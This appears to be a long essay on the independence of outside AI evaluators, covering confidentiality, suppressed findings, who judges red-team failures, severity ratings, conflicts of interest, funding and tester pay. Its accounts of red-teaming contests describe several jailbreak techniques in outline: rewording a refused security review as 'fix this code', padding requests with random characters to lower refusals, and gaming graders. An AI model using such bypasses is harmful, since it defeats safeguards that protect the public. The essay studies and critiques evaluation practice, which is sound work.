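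In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that a trusted evaluator's verdict is not enough. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies rarely make standardised risk claims that an outsider can clearly confirm or refute. Cotra therefore thinks it is premature to focus on "verifying" and "auditing", and argues that the field cannot develop safety standards if it must rely on opaque judgement. An accountant can give a useful opinion on private records because other accountants apply much the same rules, but AI evaluators are still working out their rules and need to see one another's evidence to do so.

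A company's own summary can also leave out doubts that appear in its private report. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate of the speedup just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, but it hid how close that estimate was to two and how unsure the company was.

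In October 2026, Stan (2026) reported in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, out of concern for trade secrets. The article cited Reuters. Later embedded-assessment pilots with OpenAI let evaluators tell the public about important restrictions.

### Nathan Labenz and the GPT-4 red team

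A tester lost his access in an early dispute over confidentiality. Nathan Labenz, host of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, joined OpenAI's red team for GPT-4 in 2022. By his account, the early model would help with anything, from diagnosing a skin condition to planning a terrorist attack. OpenAI later gave the testers a "safety" version, which he found almost as compliant, and the company could not tell him in detail how it planned to control future models.

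Labenz consulted friends in AI safety research, who advised him to take his concerns to OpenAI's board before going any further. The board member he spoke to had not tried GPT-4 and knew little about it. Labenz urged the member to try the model and to investigate the gap between what it could do and how well OpenAI could control it. According to the outline of his story in The Cognitive Revolution's *From Poetry to Programming*, OpenAI then removed him from the testing programme over his conversations.

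Labenz told the full story in November 2023, just after the board dismissed Sam Altman, in The Cognitive Revolution's essay *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?* He did not think his actions had led to the dismissal. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, later carried his account on its podcast. He also credits OpenAI with taking safety more seriously after the period he describes.

OpenAI does not appear to have given its own account of the removal, and it may have had an ordinary reason. Labenz had discussed an unreleased model with people outside the company, which would break the rules in the excerpts that OpenAI published three years later, though his own agreement may have been different. Speaking to a director is harder to count as a leak, because the board is part of the company. Without OpenAI's account, it is unclear which conversation caused the removal. Other testers could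 still reasonably conclude that raising a concern with anyone except their usual contacts is risky. Direct access to the board, as proposed in the evaluators' open letter, would reduce that risk.

### Delay, suppression and the public record

A developer that controls publication can harm the public by removing the evidence for a published conclusion, delaying a report, or suppressing a finding altogether. METR's reports document the removal of evidence in detail, and the clearest example is the assessment of Anthropic's research.

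There is less evidence of delay. METR gave OpenAI a draft of its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 14 November 2025 and published it the same month, so the review took at most sixteen days. METR's work for the Frontier Risk Report ran through February and March 2026, and the report appeared on 19 May. Some of that time must have been spent on analysis and writing, so the dates don't show how long the companies took to approve the evidence. Labenz waited about a year to tell his full story, by which time GPT-4 had been public for eight months. It isn't clear how much of the wait was due to his agreement.

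No evaluation organisation appears to have said publicly that a developer refused to let it publish a finding. This is weak evidence that such refusals don't happen, because OpenAI's supplier terms make both the finding and the agreement confidential. A supplier that announced that OpenAI had blocked a report would probably be breaking its contract.

The evaluators' own precautions make a blocked report even harder to notice. METR (2026) lists six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved may know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename. This protects METR's partners from leaks, but if a project ended without a report, many of METR's own staff might not know anything was missing.

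Published reports cannot show how often developers refuse publication, because the public never sees the blocked ones. If a developer approved nine reports and blocked a tenth, the public would see nine reports, some of them critical, and might conclude that the company never blocked anything. Testers may also leave out findings they expect the developer to reject, so the developer never has to refuse. NDAs kept some of the contracted testers in Singh and colleagues' study quiet. Bounty hunters may face confidentiality terms too, and usually have no organisation to argue on their behalf.

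Medical researchers faced a similar problem when drug companies published their successful trials but not their failed ones. Public registers now list many trials before they begin, so outsiders can ask what happened to one whose results never appeared. A register of AI evaluations could let outsiders do the same without revealing any results. It could withhold the name of an unreleased model until launch, provided that it recorded who was testing for which developer and when the work began.

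## Who decides what counts as a failure

A developer may deny that there was a failure even when the tester is free to publish. In June 2026 the US government learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way round the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had just released. According to Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, the researchers gave the model code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. The model refused to review the code for security issues but complied when they asked it to "fix this code". On 12 June the government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and a related model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

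Katie Moussouris, who founded Luta Security, read the Amazon paper at Anthropic's request. She saw nothing wrong with Fable 5's behavior, because defenders need a model that can repair code and test the repair. Anthropic treated the technique as a minor bypass. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several less capable models could find the same flaws, and that the safeguards deliberately block many harmless requests to leave a margin for error. The government considered the finding serious enough to restrict the model.

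Moussouris was judging whether the model had broken a rule, Anthropic was judging how severe the breach was, and the government was deciding whether the model should stay available. Developers usually make all three judgments themselves. Here the government's intervention changed the outcome. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more coding requests that are harmless, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

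### Whether the model broke a rule

A developer writes a policy on what its model should refuse, and a person or another AI system compares the model's output with that policy. According to Ahmad and colleagues, OpenAI staff make the final decision on examples that outside testers have rated. In a public contest in February 2025, Anthropic gave much of the judging to its own model, Claude.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a contest in which participants attacked a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests and answers. The contest had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons that the model was supposed to refuse. Anthropic defined a universal jailbreak as a prompting strategy that could extract detailed, harmful information on all eight questions. Claude graded each answer by comparing it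 with one from an internal model without safeguards and deciding whether the two shared enough detail.

The contest's 339 participants spent roughly 3,700 hours on it. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two. Anthropic ruled that one of them had found a universal jailbreak. It called another entrant's method borderline because the entrant had fed the model parts of one answer and made significant changes for some of the other questions. The remaining two had also obtained detailed answers to every question, but HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* says they used several separate jailbreaks. Anthropic gave awards to all four. Depending on the definition of failure, the safeguards failed against one, two or four entrants.

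Early in the contest, a fault in the interface let some participants, including the well-known jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator, advance without getting harmful answers from the model. VentureBeat's *Anthropic claims new AI security method blocks 95% of jailbreaks* reported that nobody had yet broken the model "based on Anthropic's definition", and that people on X were criticising the company. Anthropic's definition was reasonable on this point, since passing a level through a website fault doesn't show whether the classifiers block information on chemical weapons. But outsiders had to trust the company to decide which passes were valid.

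The automated grader also made mistakes. It refused to grade about 1% of all submissions and 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic calculated that 0.26% of all submissions would have had a different outcome on a second run of the grader. It regraded the submissions of two people who had passed seven levels but not the eighth. The errors were few and Anthropic disclosed them, but Anthropic was checking its own grader.

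The definition of failure was also disputed. Before the public contest, Anthropic had run a two-month private one with 183 active participants and ten forbidden questions. Nobody got answers to all ten with a single jailbreak, and Anthropic reported that its prototype had withstood the attacks. Willison (2025) objected that a jailbreak that worked on only some questions would still reveal worrying gaps. Anthropic's researchers were concerned about universal jailbreaks because these could help non-experts carry out complex scientific processes, which usually involve many steps. Both points are sound, and a developer can address both by reporting partial successes as well. For the public contest, Anthropic published how many people had passed each level.

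A strict definition doesn't prevent false successes either. VentureBeat reports that most of the private testers exploited the grading rubric instead of defeating the safeguards. Some reworded a forbidden question until it was nearly harmless. Others got the model to write answers so long that they were more likely to be graded as successes. Anthropic's researchers concluded that the evaluation protocol was probably the weakest part of their system.

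### How severe the failure was

A flaw's severity rating influences how quickly the company fixes it and how much attention it gets. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that testers cannot see the rubric used in OpenAI's and Anthropic's bug bounties for jailbreaks involving biological, chemical and similar weapons. Adam Gleave heads FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers. In his experience, the companies listen but contest the severity of findings, set their own timetable for fixes and do not guarantee that they will act.

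Companies have a motive to give low ratings because they like to advertise that their models withstood outside attack. Testers have the opposite incentive, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave do not show how often the companies' motive affects a rating. Sometimes the tester gets no rating. In October 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

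A public dispute over Fable 5 shows what an outsider would need to check a rating. Shortly after the model launched, Pliny posted screenshots as proof of a jailbreak. Anthropic told SecurityWeek (*Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*) that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. An outsider would need the company's records to confirm the first claim. Checking the second requires enough knowledge of the subject to judge whether the answers would help an attacker.

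In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The rating runs from 0 to 4 and combines scores on four questions:

- How far does the jailbreak take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
- How many different kinds of attack does it help with?
- How little effort does it take to turn it into a working attack?
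- How easily could an attacker get hold of the technique?

The company may raise the resulting rating if it thinks the formula understates the danger, but it is not allowed to lower it. This limits its ability to play down a finding, although someone still has to choose the four scores.

Because the scale measures the danger a jailbreak adds, the same failure can receive different ratings. Anthropic gives the example of a model that finds Log4Shell, a serious software flaw discovered in 2021. If a jailbreak had led a model to find the flaw before any other tool could, it would have been rated severe. Today it would be rated zero, because every security scanner detects the flaw. A company's jailbreaks will therefore look less severe as its rivals' models become more capable, even if its own safeguards have not improved. A trusted tester can also lower the rating by keeping a technique confidential,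 since it may then score zero on the fourth question. The scale is a sensible measure of immediate danger but a poor measure of how well the safeguards worked.

### Whether it should stop a release

Developers make release decisions under their own safety policies, which are meant to keep the risks from their models at an acceptable level. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve companies with such a policy. The policies often set out what a company will do if a model reaches a threshold of dangerous capability. But the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that even the fuller policies of five leading developers sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear rules about who decides.

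The outside review of OpenAI's retraining experiments on gpt-oss shows how this can limit a tester. The experiments were meant to show whether a malicious actor could push the model over the "High" capability threshold in OpenAI's policy. METR published its account in October 2025. It had made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI said it had adopted nine. METR counted eight as fully adopted and one as partly adopted:

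| Kind of recommendation | Made | Adopted | Partly adopted | Not adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ways to draw out the model's full ability | 7 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Requests for other information | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **17** | **8** | **1** | **8** |

OpenAI adopted five of the six recommendations that METR had marked as urgent. It reran its tests on a corrected version of ProtocolQA, a benchmark about laboratory protocols, and trained the model on similar material to see whether its score would rise.

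The sixth urgent recommendation was to set clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI replied that it used "a holistic process" based on test results, likely threats, available safeguards and other considerations. When METR raised the matter again, the company said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical risks. It did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them.

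Without the thresholds, outsiders cannot tell which results matter. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA. That one result would have kept o3 from counting as High if a model had to beat the experts on all four tests, but not if three were enough. METR could help OpenAI measure gpt-oss more accurately, but could not check what the measurements meant for the release.

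OpenAI asked for recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and did not ask METR to judge whether releasing the weights was wise or whether the thresholds were valid. When METR submitted its report for approval, it had to remove a passage comparing OpenAI's published paper with an earlier draft. The passage came from METR's discussion of the missing criteria, so removing it made it harder for readers to see how OpenAI had responded on that point.

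### Two volunteer events at DEF CON

The Generative Red Team exercises at the DEF CON security conference in 2023 and 2024 tried two alternatives to having developers judge the results alone. The slides in *Generative Red Team Challenge* give figures from the first results of the 2023 event, and *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2024 event from the judges' side.

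| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Eight, from eight companies, with their names hidden | One, the openly published OLMo |
| Who set the tasks | The organisers, who consulted the companies and other partners | The testers, who looked for behaviour that departed from the model's documentation |
| Who judged | Seven judges | A panel from OLMo's developer, the Allen Institute for AI, and its partner, UL Research Institutes |
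| Participants | 2,244 | 495 |
| Submissions | 6,384 | 200 |
| Accepted | 2,702, or 42% | McGregor and colleagues give no total |
| After a rejection | Testers could apparently try again | Testers could revise the report, argue in person or appeal to independent experts |

Participants in the 2023 Defcon contest had 50 minutes and a choice of 21 tasks, according to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*. Some tasks had a clear answer, such as getting the model to reveal a hidden credit card number. Others required judgement, such as getting it to excuse human rights violations. At an earlier trial, one organiser could not grade several submissions because he lacked the cultural background. AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap* concludes that one person could sort the submissions but that final grades needed more than one person. The organisers' accounts do not describe an appeal process,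 but the winner had 21 of 24 submissions accepted, which suggests that people could try again after a rejection.

The 2024 organisers gave testers a model card, a document describing the model's purpose and performance. Testers had to show that the card was wrong or incomplete. AI Village's *Announcing Generative Red Team 2 at DEF CON 32* promised that independent experts would settle disputes and that the organisers would publish every report and appeal. McGregor and colleagues mostly describe discussion and resubmission instead of formal appeals. The judges sat in a corner of the room, and volunteers helped testers argue their case and improve their reports.

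Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at CSET, won the prize for the best single report by showing that OLMo readily summarised laws that did not exist. In CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, he recalls asking it for help with a Nevada bill on "AI sanitation", for example. The judges liked his report but wanted 20 different prompts instead of eight, so he wrote 12 more. The developer then added a warning about professional advice to the model card. According to McGregor and colleagues, other documentation that the testers had not seen already ruled out legal advice. Whether OLMo had failed therefore depended partly on which document the judges used as the standard.

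The 2024 judges also had trouble working out what had failed. While reading reports, they discovered that the event's set-up connected OLMo to its safety filter more permissively than they had expected, which made jailbreaks easier. The testers had no way of knowing this. Some of their reports described a weakness in the set-up that another product using the same model might not have.

### What counts as evidence

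The two events also required different kinds of proof. In 2023 a single bad conversation was enough, but the 2024 judges wanted evidence of a pattern, because a language model's answers are partly random. AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes* points out that if a model behaves properly 99% of the time, a tester needs only about 100 attempts, on average, to find a failure. One bad answer is therefore weak evidence of how often the model fails.

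Suppose the model card says that the model refuses at least 95% of toxic questions. A tester tries a fair sample of 20 and gets answers to three. A model that refused exactly 95% would do this badly or worse about 8% of the time by chance, so this is only weak evidence against the card. If the tester gets 30 answers from 200 questions, the failure rate is the same, but it would happen by chance less than once in a million times. The tester must also count every attempt, including those the model refused. The 2024 system recorded all prompts and answers, which stopped people from reporting only their successes.

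Farley, in *Generative Red Team 2 Review*, describes learning this standard during the event. He had found that adding random characters to a request often stopped OLMo from refusing it. After he tested this on many prompts, the developer added to the model card that random characters could reduce refusals of malicious requests from 90% to between 66% and 72%. That figure is more useful to a buyer than a screenshot of one bad answer.

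Requiring statistical proof makes sense for flaws that do harm through repetition, such as false legal advice. It makes less sense when a model gives instructions for making a nerve agent, because a single detailed answer could cause a disaster, even if it took many attempts to get. A developer that demanded a pattern in such a case could dismiss a dangerous finding for lack of data.

In 2025, OpenAI held a public contest to find previously unreported flaws in its gpt-oss models. It named areas of interest such as deception, deliberate underperformance and leaking data. Writing for Tech Policy Press, Jen Weedon asked, "Who decides what counts as evidence?" She noted that the contest did not emphasise well-known harms, such as sexual images of children, misinformation and unhealthy attachment to chatbots. It was also unclear which flaws OpenAI already knew about and whether it had dealt with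 them.

Requiring novelty makes sense for a contest, since the sponsor learns little from repeated reports of the same flaw. But testers cannot be sure a finding is new without seeing the list of known ones. Contest results are also a poor guide to the model's overall safety, because a known flaw that nobody has fixed may do more harm than a new one. Weedon wanted OpenAI to explain how it chose which risks to fix and how it weighed different people's views.

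Judges can also demand stronger proof of findings that contradict the developer. AI Village's *Rubric* for the 2024 event told testers they would face a higher standard if they disputed something the developer's published tests already covered. A good test is evidence, so overturning its result should take more proof than filling a gap. But if the original test was poor, this rule makes its errors harder to correct.

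### Why fixed criteria help testers too

Testers who know the criteria in advance can decide whether a test is worth their time and what evidence to collect. They can also object if the developer changes the criteria after seeing a result. Entrants in a contest run by GSMA, the mobile industry association, cannot rely on fixed criteria. Under the rules published in *Gen AI Red Team Challenge*, GSMA may change the judging criteria at any time without notice, its decision is final, and it will not correspond about it.

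Even well-meaning judges can cause trouble by changing the rules. At the 2024 DEF CON event, the panel first rejected single examples, then created a small award for them. At the end of the first day, it excluded jailbreaks from that award because so many had arrived. McGregor and colleagues report that these decisions frustrated one security engineer, although the small award kept him interested and he went on to win several larger ones. Shea-Blymyer recalls that the organisers also began to require reports in English because the judges struggled with languages such as Japanese and Korean. This ruled out flaws that appear only in other languages.

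Fixed criteria make results easier to compare if the systems are comparable too. In 2023 the tasks were the same for all eight models. However, according to the organisers' report, quoted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), some companies supplied research models with little safety training and others supplied systems with extra layers of protection. A high failure rate could therefore mean that a company had entered a less protected version. In its 2025 contest, Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged so that everyone attacked the same defences.

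Criteria written in advance cannot cover harms that nobody has foreseen. The 2024 model card did not mention legal advice, and Shea-Blymyer could raise it only because the rules let testers choose their own subject. Organisers can set the standard of proof beforehand and still let testers choose the subject.

### Options for independent judgement

A developer could register its criteria before testing begins. METR would ideally like companies to publish their risk thresholds and not change them for each new model. Because companies sometimes need to add new tests, it suggests a compromise: companies would update the thresholds regularly and share them with the public or outside reviewers before any evaluation that uses them. OpenAI's internal registration may have stopped its own staff from changing the criteria, but outsiders cannot check. Publishing a threshold as a test score would reveal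 very little about how to build a weapon. It would not prove that the threshold was safe, but critics could challenge it before the release.

An outside panel could judge severity, but it would need specialists, since someone who can tell a real exploit from a useless one may know nothing about nerve agents or election law. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would grade jailbreaks against a common rubric and notify every affected company. It would resemble the CERT Coordination Center, which has handled reports of software flaws since 1988. Developers would help write the rubric and fund the awards, so the clearinghouse would need protection from their influence. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to the CERT Coordination Center, but its success depends on whether developers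 respond.

An appeal process needs fewer experts because they examine only disputed cases. Under Barton-Cooper and Gleave's plan, the developer would grade each report, and the tester could ask an independent expert to review the grade. The developer's leaders could overrule the expert, but the decision would appear in published statistics. This would leave the developer with the last word but discourage it from overruling experts often. An appeal doesn't help someone who never receives a decision, as happened to Barton-Cooper, unless the rules treat a long silence as a rejection.

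Developers could publish the reports they reject. McGregor and colleagues suggest a public board of successful and perhaps unsuccessful reports, mainly so that testers can learn what judges want. It would also let outsiders see whether the judges were consistent. A report that contains a working attack may be too dangerous to publish in full, but a company could still give the number of rejected reports, their subjects and the reasons. If one company rejected nine in ten reports and its rivals rejected half, testers and customers could ask it to explain the difference, although this information would not prove that any particular rejection was wrong.

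## Who pays testers, how much, and what follows from it

A developer that rejects a bounty hunter's report keeps the prize money. Evaluation organisations do not run that risk with OpenAI, which says it never makes an assessor's payment depend on the results. OpenAI offers to pay all its third-party assessors because it wants the field to have stable funding. It may pay them directly, cover what they spend on using its models, or both, though some decline the offer.

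If evaluators earned more for a favourable report, people would have little reason to believe it. A fixed fee removes that direct incentive, but an evaluator that depends on fees still has a reason to please the developer, who can respond to a critical report by hiring someone else next time.

### What evaluation organisations accept

METR refuses money from AI companies and is funded mainly by donations. It also turns down donations from employees of frontier AI companies, including gifts they direct others to make. But it accepts many free tokens from developers. Its founder, Beth Barnes, has written that several companies also give METR free access for research when it is not evaluating a particular model.

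Apollo Research generally charges for its work. According to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it wants evaluation to resemble older industries in which people get a fair market price for their work. It will not accept fees that depend on the outcome, or grants or investments from companies it tests or expects to test. Employees with a financial interest in a company take no part in evaluating it.

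Other organisations, including SecureBio, decide case by case whether to take a developer's money. Transluce is not taking payment for its six-week pilot inside OpenAI, although OpenAI is providing the computing power, devices and a temporary workspace.

Free computing can be worth a lot. If a test uses 10 billion tokens and the developer normally charges $10 per million, the free tokens are worth $100,000. An evaluator that paid for them would need more donations or have to run smaller tests, which can understate what a model can do. Tokens are less tempting than cash because an evaluator cannot pay its staff with them. But the developer can stop supplying them, so an evaluator that uses free tokens for its everyday research has something to lose even between tests.

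METR can afford to refuse fees. METR's *Updates* announced in August 2026 that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. That is about four times its share of a large philanthropic grant in 2024, which was approximately $17 million according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). A small organisation without such donors may have to choose between charging developers and closing.

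### The need for another invitation

An evaluator funded by donations still needs a developer's invitation to test an unreleased model. Without one, an evaluator with $71 million can test only what the public can use, so even METR has a reason to stay on good terms with developers.

METR has described how this affected its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. It said its work relies on strong relationships with the companies and that it designed the exercise accordingly. Until it approved the use of its non-public information, any of the four participating companies could have withdrawn without the public being told. METR set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

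METR stands by its conclusions, and a careful evaluator would leave out a claim it could not defend. But if METR would have kept an equally weak claim that flattered the companies, the report could favour them even though everything in it was true. Avoiding comparisons also leaves out information that would be useful to a customer choosing between two developers.

Transluce faces the same pressure in its OpenAI pilot. It can ask for more access during the six weeks, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. The two organisations also intend to do a fuller assessment with deeper access in early 2027, but have not settled the details. Transluce may therefore be finishing its first report on OpenAI while it negotiates the terms of the second. As a safeguard, it will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.

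### Shared funders and former colleagues

Critics have also asked where the donations come from. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that some evaluators had been attacked for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Its donors have funded a great deal of AI safety research.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman argues that all but a few of the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve member organisations belong to a single network. In his account, billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities pay for organisations that evaluate those companies, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators.

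One of his examples is Page Hedley, who runs the evaluation organisation Guidelight. Hedley previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, was a research fellow at CSET, and directed the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, a charity linked to effective altruism. Longview's pooled funds also support METR. Another example is Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, who was a founding adviser to Transluce.

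Bak-Coleman's argument is about whether the public has reason to trust the evaluators; he does not show that a donor or former employer changed any finding. He takes his test from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, which tells staff to imagine publishing every detail of a possible conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider would have "materially less trust in the assessment". Bak-Coleman thinks many people would. He asks how they would feel if oil company inspectors were funded, through a charity, by people who had invested in those companies.

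The comparison is strongest when a donor still owns part of the company under test, because a damaging report could cost the donor money. It is weaker when the donor gave out of fear that AI will cause a catastrophe, because such a donor might prefer an alarming report to a reassuring one. Shared funding could still narrow what evaluators look for. If most of their donors care chiefly about catastrophes, several organisations may test whether a model could escape human control while none checks whether a housing chatbot misleads tenants.

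Former employees are also useful to evaluators. They know how a developer trains and monitors its models, and may notice when a former colleague's explanation leaves something out. A permanent ban on hiring them would make evaluators look more independent, but would probably make some evaluations worse.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, also objects to METR's social ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have to step aside. Readers can take the disclosed ties into account, but they cannot tell how much a friendship affected a particular judgement.

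### Gaps in the conflict rules

People involved in the Forum responded to Bak-Coleman by pointing him to its AEF-1 standard. He read its conflict-of-interest rules and was not reassured. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), he complains that the standard runs to about 19 pages without drawing on the large literature on the subject. The policy many medical journals follow is about one page long.

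AEF-1 asks whether anyone working on an evaluation "simultaneously" works for the developer or a direct competitor. A person who left the developer last month, or who is considering a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. The journal PNAS, by contrast, treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

Bak-Coleman found two cases in which a checklist omitted an evaluator's ties to the developer being assessed. During METR's assessment of Anthropic's research in October 2026, one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic, but the checklist recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. A former OpenAI employee worked on METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, but the report's checklist doesn't mention that person's recent job there. Bak-Coleman's source for the first case, however, is METR's own public disclosures.

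AEF-1 also bars the developer from controlling the evaluator, but it does not expressly bar a competitor from doing so. It only requires the evaluator to disclose any shares a competitor holds. In November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors, and Anthropic had invested in Goodfire the year before. The public announcements do not say whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. If the investment did cause bias, it would be more likely to make Goodfire too hard on OpenAI than too easy. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter has a stricter rule against ownership by any frontier company, but a minority investment might not count as ownership.

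Bak-Coleman illustrates several gaps in the AEF-1 standard with a hypothetical brother and sister who found an AI company with their father's money. The brother gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and starts an evaluation organisation with a grant from the father's charity. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary. According to Bak-Coleman, no specific question on the standard's checklist would catch any of this. He also objects that donors may have undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and that the standard cannot stop a developer from using future access as leverage.

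The Forum could close most of these gaps by asking a few more questions, about the past four years, pending job offers, close relatives and donors' shareholdings. The protocols that OpenAI published for its embedded assessors already include conflict disclosures and cool-off periods, which normally make people wait before they switch sides. AEF-1 also has a general rule that relevant conflicts must be disclosed, so the brother in the example would arguably break the standard if he kept quiet. The evaluators do not appear to have replied publicly to the second post, which came out on 3 December 2026.

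A longer disclosure form would not remove the conflict of interest that comes from wanting future access. Every evaluator that hopes to test the next model has this conflict, regardless of who its donors and relatives are.

### A common fund

One way to weaken the link between developer and evaluator is to have someone else choose and pay the evaluator. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose an AI Assessment Fund, which would work as follows:

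1. Leading AI companies pay in a fixed share of what they invest in general-purpose AI, for instance 0.05% of their capital spending on it. Charities may add money.
2. An independent non-profit runs the fund, with advice from industry and civil society.
3. The fund sets minimum requirements for assessors, such as experience in red-teaming and good security.
4. The fund selects an assessor for each job and pays the bill.
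5. An assessor that works with only one company has to move on after a set period.

Koivula and Tlaie also want a protected way for assessors to report interference, and sanctions for companies that retaliate. They compare the plan to the origins of TÜV, the German inspection system. After a boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers.

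Top companies were spending $19 billion to $100 billion on capital when Koivula and Tlaie wrote, so each would pay roughly $10 million to $50 million into the fund. Even $10 million would cover at least 16 basic audits at the upper end of Brundage and colleagues' cost estimate. The fund would also grow with the industry, whereas donations depend on philanthropists' interests.

Under this formula, a developer that rents its computing power from a cloud company could pay little, even if it trains some of the most capable models, because it may have little capital spending of its own. A levy on all spending on AI training and operation would be harder to avoid, but the fund would need to see more of each company's accounts.

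Who controls the fund also matters. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum bring together the founding members and provide the first money, since it has experience with a smaller safety fund. But the Forum's members are developers. If they could withdraw their contributions after a year of unfavorable reports, assessors would depend on the industry instead of on a single client. This would still be an improvement, because a single company could not cut off an assessor's income.

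The fund might not solve the problem of access. It could select and pay an assessor, but the developer could still delay access to a model or provide only a public version. Koivula and Tlaie acknowledge that assessors need sufficient access as well as money. For the fund to work, companies would have to agree in advance to give access to whichever qualified assessor it chose. Rotating assessors regularly might also be difficult because so few organisations are qualified.

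### Fees, wages and unpaid work

Individual testers usually have less choice than organisations about how a developer pays them. Among individuals, experts are paid the most. In April 2023 the Financial Times reported that most of the GPT-4 red-teamers it had interviewed earned about $100 an hour, and that they had worked 10 to 40 hours each. At that rate, an expert would have earned $1,000 to $4,000.

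Some experts receive no money. Companies may instead compensate them with prestige, credits for using the model or job opportunities (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024, *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*). A salaried professor may think these terms fair because they come with an early look at an important system. A community organiser or freelance translator may be unable to work unpaid for a week, even if they would notice problems the professor missed. Unpaid testing therefore affects who takes part and probably what they find.

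Developers also outsource red-teaming to vendors, often overseas. Gillespie and colleagues warn that dividing work among scattered, temporary workers makes it harder to trace who did it and to protect their rights.

Some of the best-documented wages are for a related job, data labelling. In January 2023, TIME reported that workers in Kenya took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour for labelling violent and sexual text, which OpenAI used to build a safety filter. OpenAI's contracts with their employer, Sama, set a rate of $12.50 an hour. These workers classified text rather than attacking a model, so we cannot infer red-teamers' pay from their wages. Still, what a developer pays a contractor can be a poor guide to what the worker earns.

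Volunteers at public events give their time knowingly, and many enjoy it. Gillespie and colleagues are more concerned about events that recruit people from marginalised groups to look for bias. These testers may have to describe painful experiences to help a company improve its product, and get little in return.

### The Sora protest

OpenAI gave several hundred artists early access to Sora, its video generator, before releasing it. On 26 November 2024, some of them protested against unpaid testing by putting a tool on the website Hugging Face that let anyone make videos with Sora through their access.

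In an open letter, the artists said that OpenAI had invited them to be early testers, red-teamers and creative partners. They now believed it was using them for "art washing", to persuade the public that artists found Sora useful. They objected to doing unpaid testing for a company worth $150 billion, and to needing OpenAI's approval before sharing anything they made. A few participants could win a screening of their films, which the artists called minimal compensation. They said they did not oppose AI as a tool for art.

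OpenAI suspended access for all the testers about three hours later. A spokesperson said that participation was voluntary, with no obligation to give feedback or use the tool. The company said that hundreds of artists had helped it prioritise features and safeguards, and that it would continue to support artists through grants and events. It released Sora to the public the following month.

OpenAI's reply answers the charge of exploitation better than the charge about publicity. The artists could stop at any time and got free use of an expensive tool, so they were not in the position of workers who needed the wages. But under OpenAI's approval rule, the public saw only videos the company had cleared, which made the programme look more like advertising than testing. The artists could have published their letter without opening the tool to strangers. Doing both got them far more attention,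 but it exposed an unreleased model to people OpenAI had not vetted and caused the other testers to lose their access.

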